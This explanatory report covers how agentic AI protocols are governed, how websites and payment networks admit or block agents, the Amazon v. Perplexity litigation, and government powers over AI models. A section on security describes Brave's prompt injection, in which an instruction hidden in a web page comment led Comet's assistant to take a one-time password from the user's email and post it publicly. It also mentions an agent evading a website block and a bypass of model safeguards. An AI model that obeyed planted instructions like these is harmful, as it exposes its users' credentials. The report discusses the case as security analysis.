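The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP. The payments company Block contributed goose, a program for running agents, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. A2A joined in August 2026. By October the foundation hosted ten projects, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026).

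In *Who Keeps It Open?*, Surtani, the foundation's technology chief, explained why publishing the code was not enough. Anyone could use goose, but Block still owned its name and decided its future, so other companies would not build their businesses on it. Surtani contrasted Android, which is open source but controlled by one company, with Kubernetes, a system for running software in data centres. Google gave Kubernetes to a neutral foundation, and now even Google's competitor Amazon contributes to it.

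Membership has a price list. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page gives these rates for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Price | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board; limited to eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | A say in who fills a shared board seat; places in working groups |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of staff | Places in working groups |
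| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Participation without a vote |

Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took all eight platinum memberships, which guarantee a board seat, when the Agentic AI Foundation launched. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members, so fewer than 3% have a guaranteed seat. The new associate members included NIST, the US standards institute, which can take part in discussions but cannot vote.

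The board decides on strategy and money. It appointed a technical committee with one representative from each platinum member. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Nalley, an Amazon employee who became chair of the board in February 2026, wrote that the committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch. Seven working groups cover subjects such as identity, security and commerce between agents. All members can join, but the chairs come from the platinum and gold tiers.

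Platinum membership does not let a company rewrite MCP. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that a project's maintainers and steering committee make its technical decisions, that no single member can steer those decisions, and that the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks. MCP and A2A have kept separate steering committees since A2A joined, according to Forkast. The Agent Client Protocol project describes its structure as similar to MCP's, with contributors at the bottom, then maintainers, then core maintainers, and finally two lead maintainers who decide whatever the others cannot settle.

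Companies can still influence a protocol by employing its maintainers and by building the products that put its rules into effect. At least one of MCP's core maintainers, Paul Carleton, works at Anthropic. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together developed an extension that lets tools display buttons and forms inside a conversation, and ChatGPT and Claude both supported it. A small developer could have proposed the same extension but could not have released it to hundreds of millions of users.

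Surtani's comparison makes a good case that a foundation can stop one company from seizing a protocol, but it is less reassuring about rules that several large companies might all want. Suppose a new rule required every agent to carry a credential that costs $10,000 a year. The rule would treat everyone alike, and all eight platinum members could easily pay, but a student with a clever shopping agent would have to give up. Competition among the members protects outsiders only where the members' interests differ.

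### A2A's committee

A2A's technical steering committee has eight seats. In March 2026 these belonged to Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM, according to the project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*. All eight companies are also paying members of the AAIF, three of them at the platinum level.

Anyone may propose a change to A2A, and maintainers accept routine ones without a vote. If people disagree, the eight-member committee votes, with one vote per company. Half the members must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present decides, so three companies can settle a question if only four attend. An electronic vote needs five of the eight.

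Independent developers cannot hold a seat on the committee during the project's start-up phase, which began with its founding in June 2025 and was due to end 18 months later, in December 2026. The eight companies then decide whether to fill seats by election or some other method. The charter allows them to open the committee to outsiders or keep the seats themselves.

### Rough consensus and the W3C

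ERC-8004 has no committee. An Ethereum standard moves from idea to draft, review, last call and final by rough consensus, or broad agreement among the participants without a formal vote. Participants discuss it on a public forum and on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code, and volunteer editors look after the process. Companies are involved too. De Rossi works for MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, and the forum thread for *ERC-8004* lists Ellis under Google.

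The stages matter less than they seem to, because developers can deploy a standard before it is final. ERC-8004 was still a draft when its registries went live, and in October 2026 *AgentValve* still called it a proposed standard. This is normal for Ethereum. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, counted 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents and found that only two had become final, though many drafts were already in use. People who object to a draft can withhold their agreement, but they can't stop anyone from deploying it, and thousands of agents may depend on it by the time the objectors win the argument.

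The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's technical standards, hosts a community group on AI agent protocols. Anyone can join a community group for free, even if their employer is not a W3C member. The group can publish specifications, but to become W3C standards, these must go through a working group, made up mostly of representatives of fee-paying organisations, and then a formal review. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TCP/IP, also lets anyone take part, and has its own dispute over automated access to websites.

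### Who does the talking

In theory, letting anyone take part should spread influence more widely than leaving decisions to a corporate committee. In *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this by comparing the public discussions of ERC-8004 and A2A. They gathered 6,030 forum posts, code proposals and comments. Removing very short texts and bot messages left 4,323 records, 142 about ERC-8004 and 4,181 about A2A.

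An AI model, MiniMax-M2.5, labelled each record by its type of argument, its stance, whether the proposal succeeded, and the author's employer. The researchers checked the employers of the 109 leading contributors by hand. They also drew a network for each project, linking people who took part in the same discussion, and measured how unequally the links were spread.

Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use to gauge income inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same number of links and close to 1 if a few people have nearly all of them. Both projects scored about 0.8, the score for a group of ten in which two people have one link each and the other eight have none.

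| | ERC-8004 | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| People in the network | 67 | 771 |
| Gini coefficient of links | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Share of links held by the top three people | 32.3% | 14.9% |
| Three people as a share of the group | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The top three in ERC-8004 were De Rossi and people from two other blockchain projects, Hats Protocol and The Graph. In A2A, two of the top three came from Google and the third came from Microsoft.

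The Gini coefficients for ERC-8004 and A2A are nearly the same, which suggests that links are about equally concentrated in both groups. The Gini coefficient is a better guide here than the share held by the top three people, because the groups differ so much in size. The top three in ERC-8004, the open process, hold about twice the share of links that the top three in A2A hold, but they are three of 67 people rather than three of 771. Compared with an equal division, the ERC-8004 leaders had about seven times as many links and the A2A leaders about 38 times as many. This doesn't prove that A2A is five times as unequal, since a few people can stand out further in a larger group.

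The ERC-8004 network does not fit the rule that Wang and Zhang describe for linking people. Most of its records come from a single forum thread, so under that rule everyone who posted there should be linked to everyone else. At most 36 of the 67 people can have come from the 36 GitHub records, which leaves at least 31 from the forum, and 31 people form 465 pairs. Wang and Zhang report only 65 links. They must have used a narrower rule, perhaps counting only direct replies, and until someone establishes which, it is hard to say exactly what the 0.804 measures. They have published their data and code, so others can check.

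Wang and Zhang's second round of analysis gives another reason for caution. They added 33 more Ethereum standards, bringing the number of Ethereum records to 1,664, and had three other AI models label everything. Inequality stayed high in both projects, but the share of people in the largest connected group rose from 33% to 92% for Ethereum and fell from 53% to 28% for A2A. Wang and Zhang suggest that Ethereum's debates happen in public while companies settle matters in private calls. That may well be true, but it can't explain why the A2A figure fell, because they reused the same A2A records.

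The AI labels affect only the findings about what people discussed, not the count of who took part. All three of the later models agreed on the type of argument in about 68% of cases. By the original labels, trust and security made up 34.5% of the ERC-8004 records and 4% of the A2A records. Wang and Zhang attribute the difference to how each project governs itself. A simpler explanation is that ERC-8004 is a standard about trust, whereas A2A is a messaging system with a lot of code to document.

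The study compares only one pair of projects, with just 142 records for one of them, so it can't show what open governance does in general. It also doesn't cover the A2A committee's meetings or Google's internal reviews, where people who seldom post may have made the most important decisions. Still, its main result, that a few people do most of the work whether or not anyone else may join in, fits what researchers found decades ago in volunteer software projects such as Apache and Mozilla.

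### What open entry secures

Anyone can build on these protocols without asking, which is a major benefit. Huawei has no seat on A2A's committee, yet it uses A2A to connect its assistant to the apps on its phones. One group has already copied ERC-8004's registry and limited ratings in its version to a scale of 0 to 100, and a service called Helixa ignores the official average and calculates its own scores. Openness also made the flaws visible. Because every rating is public, Xiong and colleagues could count suspicious reviewers, which nobody outside Amazon could do with Amazon's reviews. They reported their results to the Ethereum team.

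Influence over the text goes to people who can follow a discussion for months, which a company can pay an employee to do. A shopper or small shop owner can almost never spend that time. Hospital patients whose records two agents might trade have even less chance of a hearing, because they have no reason to know the discussion exists. Wang and Zhang add that informal leaders can be harder to challenge than official ones. A critic of A2A knows which eight companies to write to, but in a process run by rough consensus, it may be unclear who decided that an objection didn't count.

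A company committee isn't obviously worse for outsiders, then, so long as they can read the rules, use them freely and leave. Leaving is the hardest of the three. A developer who copies A2A can't bring its users along, and the Linux Foundation keeps the name. Someone who copies a blockchain can't bring its users along either. Sellers whose good ratings are all in one registry face a similar problem, because they would start with no ratings in a rival registry.

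Having a say in the protocol also does not guarantee that anyone's agent will be accepted, since a shop can follow MCP and A2A fully and still turn the agent away.

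## How companies admit or refuse agents

A company that wants to keep agents out usually starts with its terms of service, the contract that customers accept when they open an account. Amazon's terms ban robots and similar automated tools, as The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent* noted. Such a rule doesn't make agents show credentials or pass a check before they use the site. Amazon finds out afterwards, if at all, and can then close the customer's account or sue. A customer who sent an agent to buy one pair of shoes could lose their order history and a paid Prime membership.

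Most companies add technical measures. The mildest is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want. In November 2025, Amazon listed ChatGPT-User, the program OpenAI uses to fetch live information for people who ask ChatGPT a question, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Amazon had already listed the crawler that gathers OpenAI's training data. But the file has no legal force and bots can ignore it, according to eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

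To block an agent, a website must first recognise it. Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that gives the browser's name and version, but software can put any name there. Websites therefore also look at where a request comes from and how fast the visitor clicks. An agent that works inside the user's own browser, on their home connection and with their password, looks very much like the user. If a shop makes its filter strict enough to catch such agents, it will also turn away some human customers.

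### Signatures and approved lists

A cryptographic signature would remove much of this guesswork. In a method called Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the name of the site and an expiry time, so a thief who copies it can't use it on another site or after it expires. The site, or a firm such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in 2025.

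A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds OpenAI's key, but not who the user is or what the user asked for, so some firms now sell further checks under the name Know Your Agent. Signatures work better for agents that run on a company's own servers, where the company can keep the key secret. Perplexity's Comet runs on its users' computers, and a secret key shipped to all of them would soon leak. Engineers could give each device its own short-lived key, but this takes more work and may reveal more about the user to the shop.

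After identifying an agent, a website still has to decide whether to admit it. Many small websites leave that decision to Cloudflare, which says it serves about a fifth of all websites. Cloudflare keeps lists of bots and agents whose identity it has verified, and companies apply to have theirs included. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, accusing the company of disguising crawlers that websites had tried to block. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken requests made for individual users for crawling, and had blamed it for another company's traffic. Removal from Cloudflare's list can shut an agent out of many websites at once, including some whose owners don't know about the dispute.

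### Payment credentials

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature. A Visa-approved agent signs its request to the shop, indicates whether it is browsing or buying, and can include details that help the shop recognise a returning customer. The shop checks the signature against keys that Visa lists. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a registered agent and to limits the cardholder has approved. A thief who stole the shoe buyer's token could not use it with other software, and the bank could cancel the token without cancelling the card.

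A refusal here may be only a minor inconvenience to the principal. The agent can still find the shoes, and the principal can type in the card number at the checkout. Refusal does much more harm to a small company whose agent neither card network will approve, because shops that rely on these schemes will tend to treat its agent as a likely fraud.

In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets websites admit agents based on payment instead of identity. The name comes from 402, a code meaning "payment required" that the web's designers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. When an agent requests a page, the website's server replies with this code, a price and an account to pay. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The server, or a service that Coinbase calls a facilitator, checks the signature and the balance and sends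 the payment to a blockchain, and the server sends the agent the page.

The x402 protocol makes very small purchases practical. A common American card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents comes to $3.78 on a $120 pair of shoes, but on a one-cent article it would be 30 times the price. The agent also needs no account with the website. Coinbase runs a facilitator that screens payments against sanctions lists, so a company can still block some payments, although a website may use another facilitator or check payments itself. The protocol gives buyers less protection than a card does. If the shoes never arrive, the buyer's bank can reverse a card payment, whereas the recipient of an x402 payment must agree to refund it. A shop can still refuse agents by not quoting them a price.

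### The model provider's account

A model provider can stop an agent at every website at once by closing the account it uses, while a website that blocks the agent protects only itself. The agent sends an account key with each request to the model, and the provider monitors how customers use their accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state were using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it closed their accounts.

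Providers can also cut off access for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude it sold to Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, with only a few days' notice. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. An agent's maker can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, so a suspension is seldom permanent, but the agent may work less well or not at all for customers in the meantime.

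### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first big court case about these powers, Amazon's suit against Perplexity, began after Perplexity's Comet agent evaded a block. Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network. Comet instead used customers' own accounts. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports, citing the complaint, that Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it.

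In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused the company of deliberately evading identification. It objected that Perplexity claimed broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon also complained that Perplexity's assistant, Comet, did not let shoppers add items to a delivery already on its way. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

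Amazon sued Perplexity in San Francisco in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s, and a similar Californian law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity answered that passwords stayed on users' own computers and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads".

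On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains her reasoning that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity, and that customers could delegate shopping to an agent but could not give permission on Amazon's behalf. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused her order while Perplexity appealed.

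The appeal depended on which computer performs each step. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and follows the instructions that come back, but only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The judges took this description largely from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others.

Rijo reports that Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at a checkout. Amazon's analogy was an arsonist who blames the postman for delivering a mail bomb, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, as Stockopedia reported.

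On 4 August the panel ruled unanimously for Perplexity and lifted the injunction. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and Judge Milan Smith wrote that "whoever" means a person. Because the assistant is a tool, the user is the one accessing Amazon. Perplexity does not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Californian claim failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. They were not persuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included a concern that the assistant might not choose the best price, or by its cybersecurity worries.

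The ruling had to address *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a website that combined people's social media accounts. With its users' permission, it had promotional messages sent through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable. Power's own systems had acted on Facebook's site, whereas every request from Comet came from the user's computer. Ropes & Gray adds that the judges in the earlier case mostly discussed authorisation and assumed, with little analysis, that Power had accessed Facebook's servers.

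Amazon can hardly see the difference, because the same clicks could arrive either way. It made its best argument in its request for a rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A user may say only "order paper towels". Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, presents the stored password and clicks through to the checkout, so the user never chose to visit Amazon. This is a serious problem for the claim that the user is the one who enters. It matters less for the rest of the ruling, since Perplexity's servers don't become visitors just because the user picked no shop. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

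Amazon returned to the district court on 21 September with an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company now relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a claim that server evidence contradicted. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers contacted its own, the August ruling will lose the fact it most depends on.

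### What the ruling leaves to Amazon

The ruling does not require Amazon to admit agents. The judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can succeed even when anti-hacking claims fail. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled under the same federal anti-hacking law for hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. A lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages.

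A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and in Amazon's case most of them are its own customers. A post on Eric Goldman's blog raises the possibility that if Perplexity escapes liability, Amazon might have claims against Comet's users instead. Few retailers would want to sue their customers. Amazon has more reason to argue that Perplexity induced customers to break their agreements, or that it wrongfully interfered with Amazon's computers. The appeals court left such claims open.

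Amazon can also go on blocking agents itself without a judge's permission, although in August it lost a way to punish companies whose agents get around its blocks. It began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of 20 September, ten days after losing its bid for a rehearing. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use.

Agents that run on a company's own servers may fare worse in court than Comet did. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, the agent used a browser on OpenAI's machines, so any requests it made to Amazon came from OpenAI, much as Power's systems had acted on Facebook. Cooley and Ropes & Gray think this kind of direct contact could lead a court to find that the company itself accessed the site. Greater company control over the agent could lead to the same finding.

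The ruling gives developers a reason to run agents on the user's computer, where they carry less risk under the anti-hacking law than agents on a company's servers. But shops find these agents harder to recognise, since agents on a company's servers are the easiest to identify with a signature. If developers do this, more agents will be hard to tell from human customers, and shops will have more reason to filter strictly.

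### The dispute over standards for automated access

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is arguing over what website owners should be able to ask of automated visitors. Engineers invented robots.txt in 1994 for search engines' crawlers, and the IETF made it a formal standard in 2022. Two IETF groups began related work in 2025. One is drafting a vocabulary publishers could use to state whether AI companies may use their pages, for example to train models. The other is working on Web Bot Auth, a way for bots to prove their identity to websites.

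Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent is more like a crawler or a browser. Nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before opening a page. Perplexity has treated pages it fetches at a user's request the same way, and generally ignores the file for them. Publishers reply that an assistant that reads ten articles and returns one paragraph has used their work without showing an advertisement or bringing them a reader.

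Bot traffic also costs site operators money. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Crawlers read obscure pages that few people visit, and these cost more to serve than popular ones. Without reliable identification, an operator has to admit nearly every visitor or guess which ones to block. A signature would let a well-behaved company show that it did not send the requests an impostor makes in its name.

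The Electronic Frontier Foundation has argued for open access in the Perplexity litigation. Commenting on the August ruling, it wrote that large companies too often use the anti-hacking law "to bully upstarts and innovators", and that even developers who only build new ways for people to reach websites worry about it. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a similar warning from the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union that Amazon's reading of the law would chill journalism and public-interest research.

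The concern these groups raised about a statute also applies to technical standards. A voluntary signature becomes compulsory in practice once most large sites refuse unsigned visitors. A researcher who wants to test whether a shop charges some customers more can hardly ask the shop for approval first. The Web Bot Auth group has avoided deciding which bots deserve a good reputation. That keeps it out of a dispute engineers are poorly placed to settle, but it leaves the decision to whoever maintains the most widely used list.

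Websites could protect their servers while asking for less identification than many of them want. A shop could let unsigned visitors open pages at about the rate a person does and ask for a signature only from those who want thousands of pages an hour. This would mostly solve problems like Wikimedia's while still letting in the researcher and the shoe buyer. It wouldn't stop fraud with stolen passwords or replace the revenue lost when nobody sees the advertisements.

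### When a company's refusal is reasonable

Security can be a good reason to refuse agents, even though the appeals court dismissed Amazon's evidence. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, hid instructions in a comment on a web page. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, its assistant followed the instructions, fetched a one-time password from the user's email and posted it publicly. Perplexity worked on a fix, but a shop can't inspect every agent for such weaknesses, and it may have to refund customers when attackers hijack their agents.

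Amazon also raised security complaints about Muse. It told reporters that Meta's agent did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Both statements could be true, since Meta may store a password that its AI model never reads.

Companies also act faster than courts. Amazon blocked Muse the same month Muse launched, while its case against Perplexity was nine months old when the appeals court lifted the injunction. Acting quickly helps less when the other side responds just as quickly, as Perplexity did in August 2025.

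A court can also hear both Amazon and Perplexity and hold them to its orders, because they are identifiable companies with assets. Courts are less useful to a shopper whose agent Amazon has turned away, since American law mostly lets a shop choose what software may use its site, and few people would sue over a small purchase.

The main objection to Amazon refusing agents is that it competes with them. Its advertising business brings in $68.6 billion, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, and depends on people browsing its pages. In May 2026 Amazon built its own assistant into its search bar and made it the default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon says it objects to outside agents partly because they bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which may help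 customers but also help Amazon sell.

An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, and compared them to food delivery apps. But some delivery apps listed restaurants without asking until states such as California required an agreement. Similarly, in January 2026 some small retailers said that Amazon had listed their products without permission for "Buy for Me", its experimental agent that orders from other retailers' websites. Amazon let them opt out, a weaker standard than the one it sets for Meta.

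A company with a large market share can profit from a block that would hurt a smaller rival. Suppose a shop makes a profit of m on an order that an agent places, and earns an extra amount a, mostly from advertising, when the shopper comes in person. If the shop blocks agents, a fraction r of the shoppers come anyway and the rest buy elsewhere. Blocking pays when

ra > (1 − r)m.

Suppose the profit on a pair of shoes is $6. If three-quarters of Amazon's shoppers would visit the site themselves when it blocked their agents, blocking is profitable if each personal visit earns more than $2 extra. A small shop that keeps only a quarter of its shoppers would need more than $18. This may help explain why Amazon blocks Muse while Shopify, whose customers are mostly smaller shops, welcomes it. The calculation assumes no security risk, so a dominant shop has a reason to block even a safe agent.

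Amazon's stated reasons may still be true, since a company can worry about fraud and protect its advertising at the same time. Its treatment of other agents will be better evidence of its motives. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. But PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reported that Amazon has signalled it may work with outside agents later, and Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* raises the possibility of OpenAI's checkout becoming an Amazon buy button. If Amazon admits partners on commercial terms and keeps out equally secure agents from companies that won't pay, security will look like a poor explanation.

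Forcing every shop to admit every agent would risk giving the owner of a popular agent too much power over shops. If most people shopped through Muse, Meta could decide which shop got each order and charge shops for a place near the top of the results. The retail consultant Scot Wingo told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be "the front door" of the internet, not its back end. Meta presumably wants the same. Amazon is large enough to bargain with Meta, but a small shoe shop would have to accept an agent that brought in half its customers.

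A small shop may welcome agents now and find the terms much worse once it depends on them, as Twitter's outside developers did. Agent makers that rely on one model provider run the same risk, as Windsurf discovered. Published criteria, advance notice and a way to appeal would make such reversals less damaging, but companies have little reason to offer these to people who can't leave. An agent that one shoe shop turns away can try another, but if Amazon, Cloudflare or a card network refuses it, the next best choice may be much worse, and competition then does little to discourage unjustified refusals.

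## What states can require, and when they can order a stop

A government can order Amazon to admit agents that the company would rather block, or order a model provider to cut off agents that every shop would welcome. Governments also have milder tools, the mildest of which is a voluntary standard.

### Voluntary standards

NIST, the US standards institute, launched a programme for agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three lines of work: helping industry develop standards and helping the United States lead in international standards bodies, supporting community-maintained open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents. NIST invited comments until 9 March on agent security, and until 2 April on a paper about how agents show their identity and authority. From April it planned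 to ask particular industries what was holding them back from adopting AI.

NIST doesn't sell agents or run a shop, so it is a more credible referee than Amazon or Meta. If it published a test for the credential that a shoe-buying agent carries, a small shop could rely on the result without trusting a competitor. The test would be voluntary, though federal agencies could ask for it when they buy software. But the announcement mentions "cementing U.S. dominance" in technology, so a Chinese company might doubt that NIST's advice is impartial.

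Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, argues that private firms will build most of the systems that agents need. People are more likely to use an agent if they can cap its spending and undo its mistakes, so developers have good reason to offer those controls. Websites will pay for ways to tell useful agents from malicious ones. The prediction has held up fairly well, since companies produced MCP, A2A, Visa's protocol and x402 without a government order.

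The incentive is weaker when a danger affects everyone at once. In Chan's example, several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their stock, and an attacker hijacks all the agents with one instruction hidden on a supplier's website. Each business chose its agent for its own purposes, and few would pay extra to make the whole system safer. Companies could pool anonymised records to spot such failures, or agree on "circuit breakers" that pause agents in an emergency, but competitors are often reluctant to share information. Similarly, the US securities regulator standardised circuit breakers for stock markets only after the crash of 1987.

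Chan identifies four gaps that governments might fill:

- companies may neglect users' interests, particularly in security and equal treatment;
- rival systems may not work together;
- nobody may build enough protection against system-wide failures;
- agents may need to present official identity documents.

Chan thinks only identity documents clearly require government action now. A private firm can write the protocol for presenting an ID, but a supplier can't confirm the ID is genuine unless the government opens its verification system. In other areas, Chan recommends that public agencies watch for problems, for example by testing new agents, and step in if they find evidence of failure.

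Chan thought it unclear whether companies would build systems that favour certain agents, and Amazon now blocks Muse while promoting its own assistant. Developers built ERC-8004's reputation registry without any government, and it filled up with ratings that prove nothing. Neither case shows that a government would do better. Chan warns that officials may lack the technical skill, or that people may avoid a state-run system for fear of surveillance.

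### Laws in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system includes them because it covers software that operates with varying levels of autonomy. The duties depend on the task. An agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, so under Article 14 its provider must let a human supervisor interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. That requirement doesn't apply to an agent that buys shoes, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them by up to 16 months.

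Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. If the shoe-buying agent chats with a human sales assistant, the assistant must be able to tell that the agent is software. Because this requirement protects people, it does not make an agent identify itself to Amazon's servers. That identification was one of the main things Amazon wanted from Perplexity.

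Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Withdrawal would work well against a model on the provider's own servers, but not against open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

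China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make providers do more of the policing. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, including agents that generate text or images for their users. A provider that finds a customer using its service illegally must act, for example by restricting or ending the service, and report the matter to the authorities. When a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other organisations take technical measures against it. The regulator doesn't need to find the agent's principal as long as it can find the provider or the company that carries the traffic.

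### The order of 12 June 2026

Late on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic had cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

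The order took effect at once, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could therefore be sure of complying only by cutting off all users' access to the models. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud division, which also offered the models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's older models stayed available, so agents that relied on Fable 5 could keep working if their makers switched them to an older model.

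If Anthropic had held proof of every user's citizenship, it could have gone on serving Americans. Similar orders would therefore give model providers a reason to ask all their users for identity documents, even for something as harmless as buying shoes. Under Lessig's distinction between certificates, a credential could prove only that its holder may lawfully use the model, without giving a name or address. The issuer would need access to official identity checks, the one thing Chan thinks governments clearly have to provide. Foreign users would still lose access.

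Commerce didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably relied on export regulations, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Officials can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. They had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

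How well the export regulations fit depends on what Anthropic was exporting. The weights, the numbers that make up a model, are the clearest case, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would therefore affect only foreign employees, perhaps including researchers who could fix the problem. The government could instead treat certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as exports. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers. A third theory is that any remote use is an export. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and that the House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

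The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to all companies would stop nearly every new release, since no provider can block every such method. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this answer, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders could not judge between them.

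Two weeks after the restrictions began, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to steps that would make Fable 5's hacking abilities harder to abuse. According to DW, Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks and address them. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another company facing similar controls could learn little from that phrase about what it would have to do.

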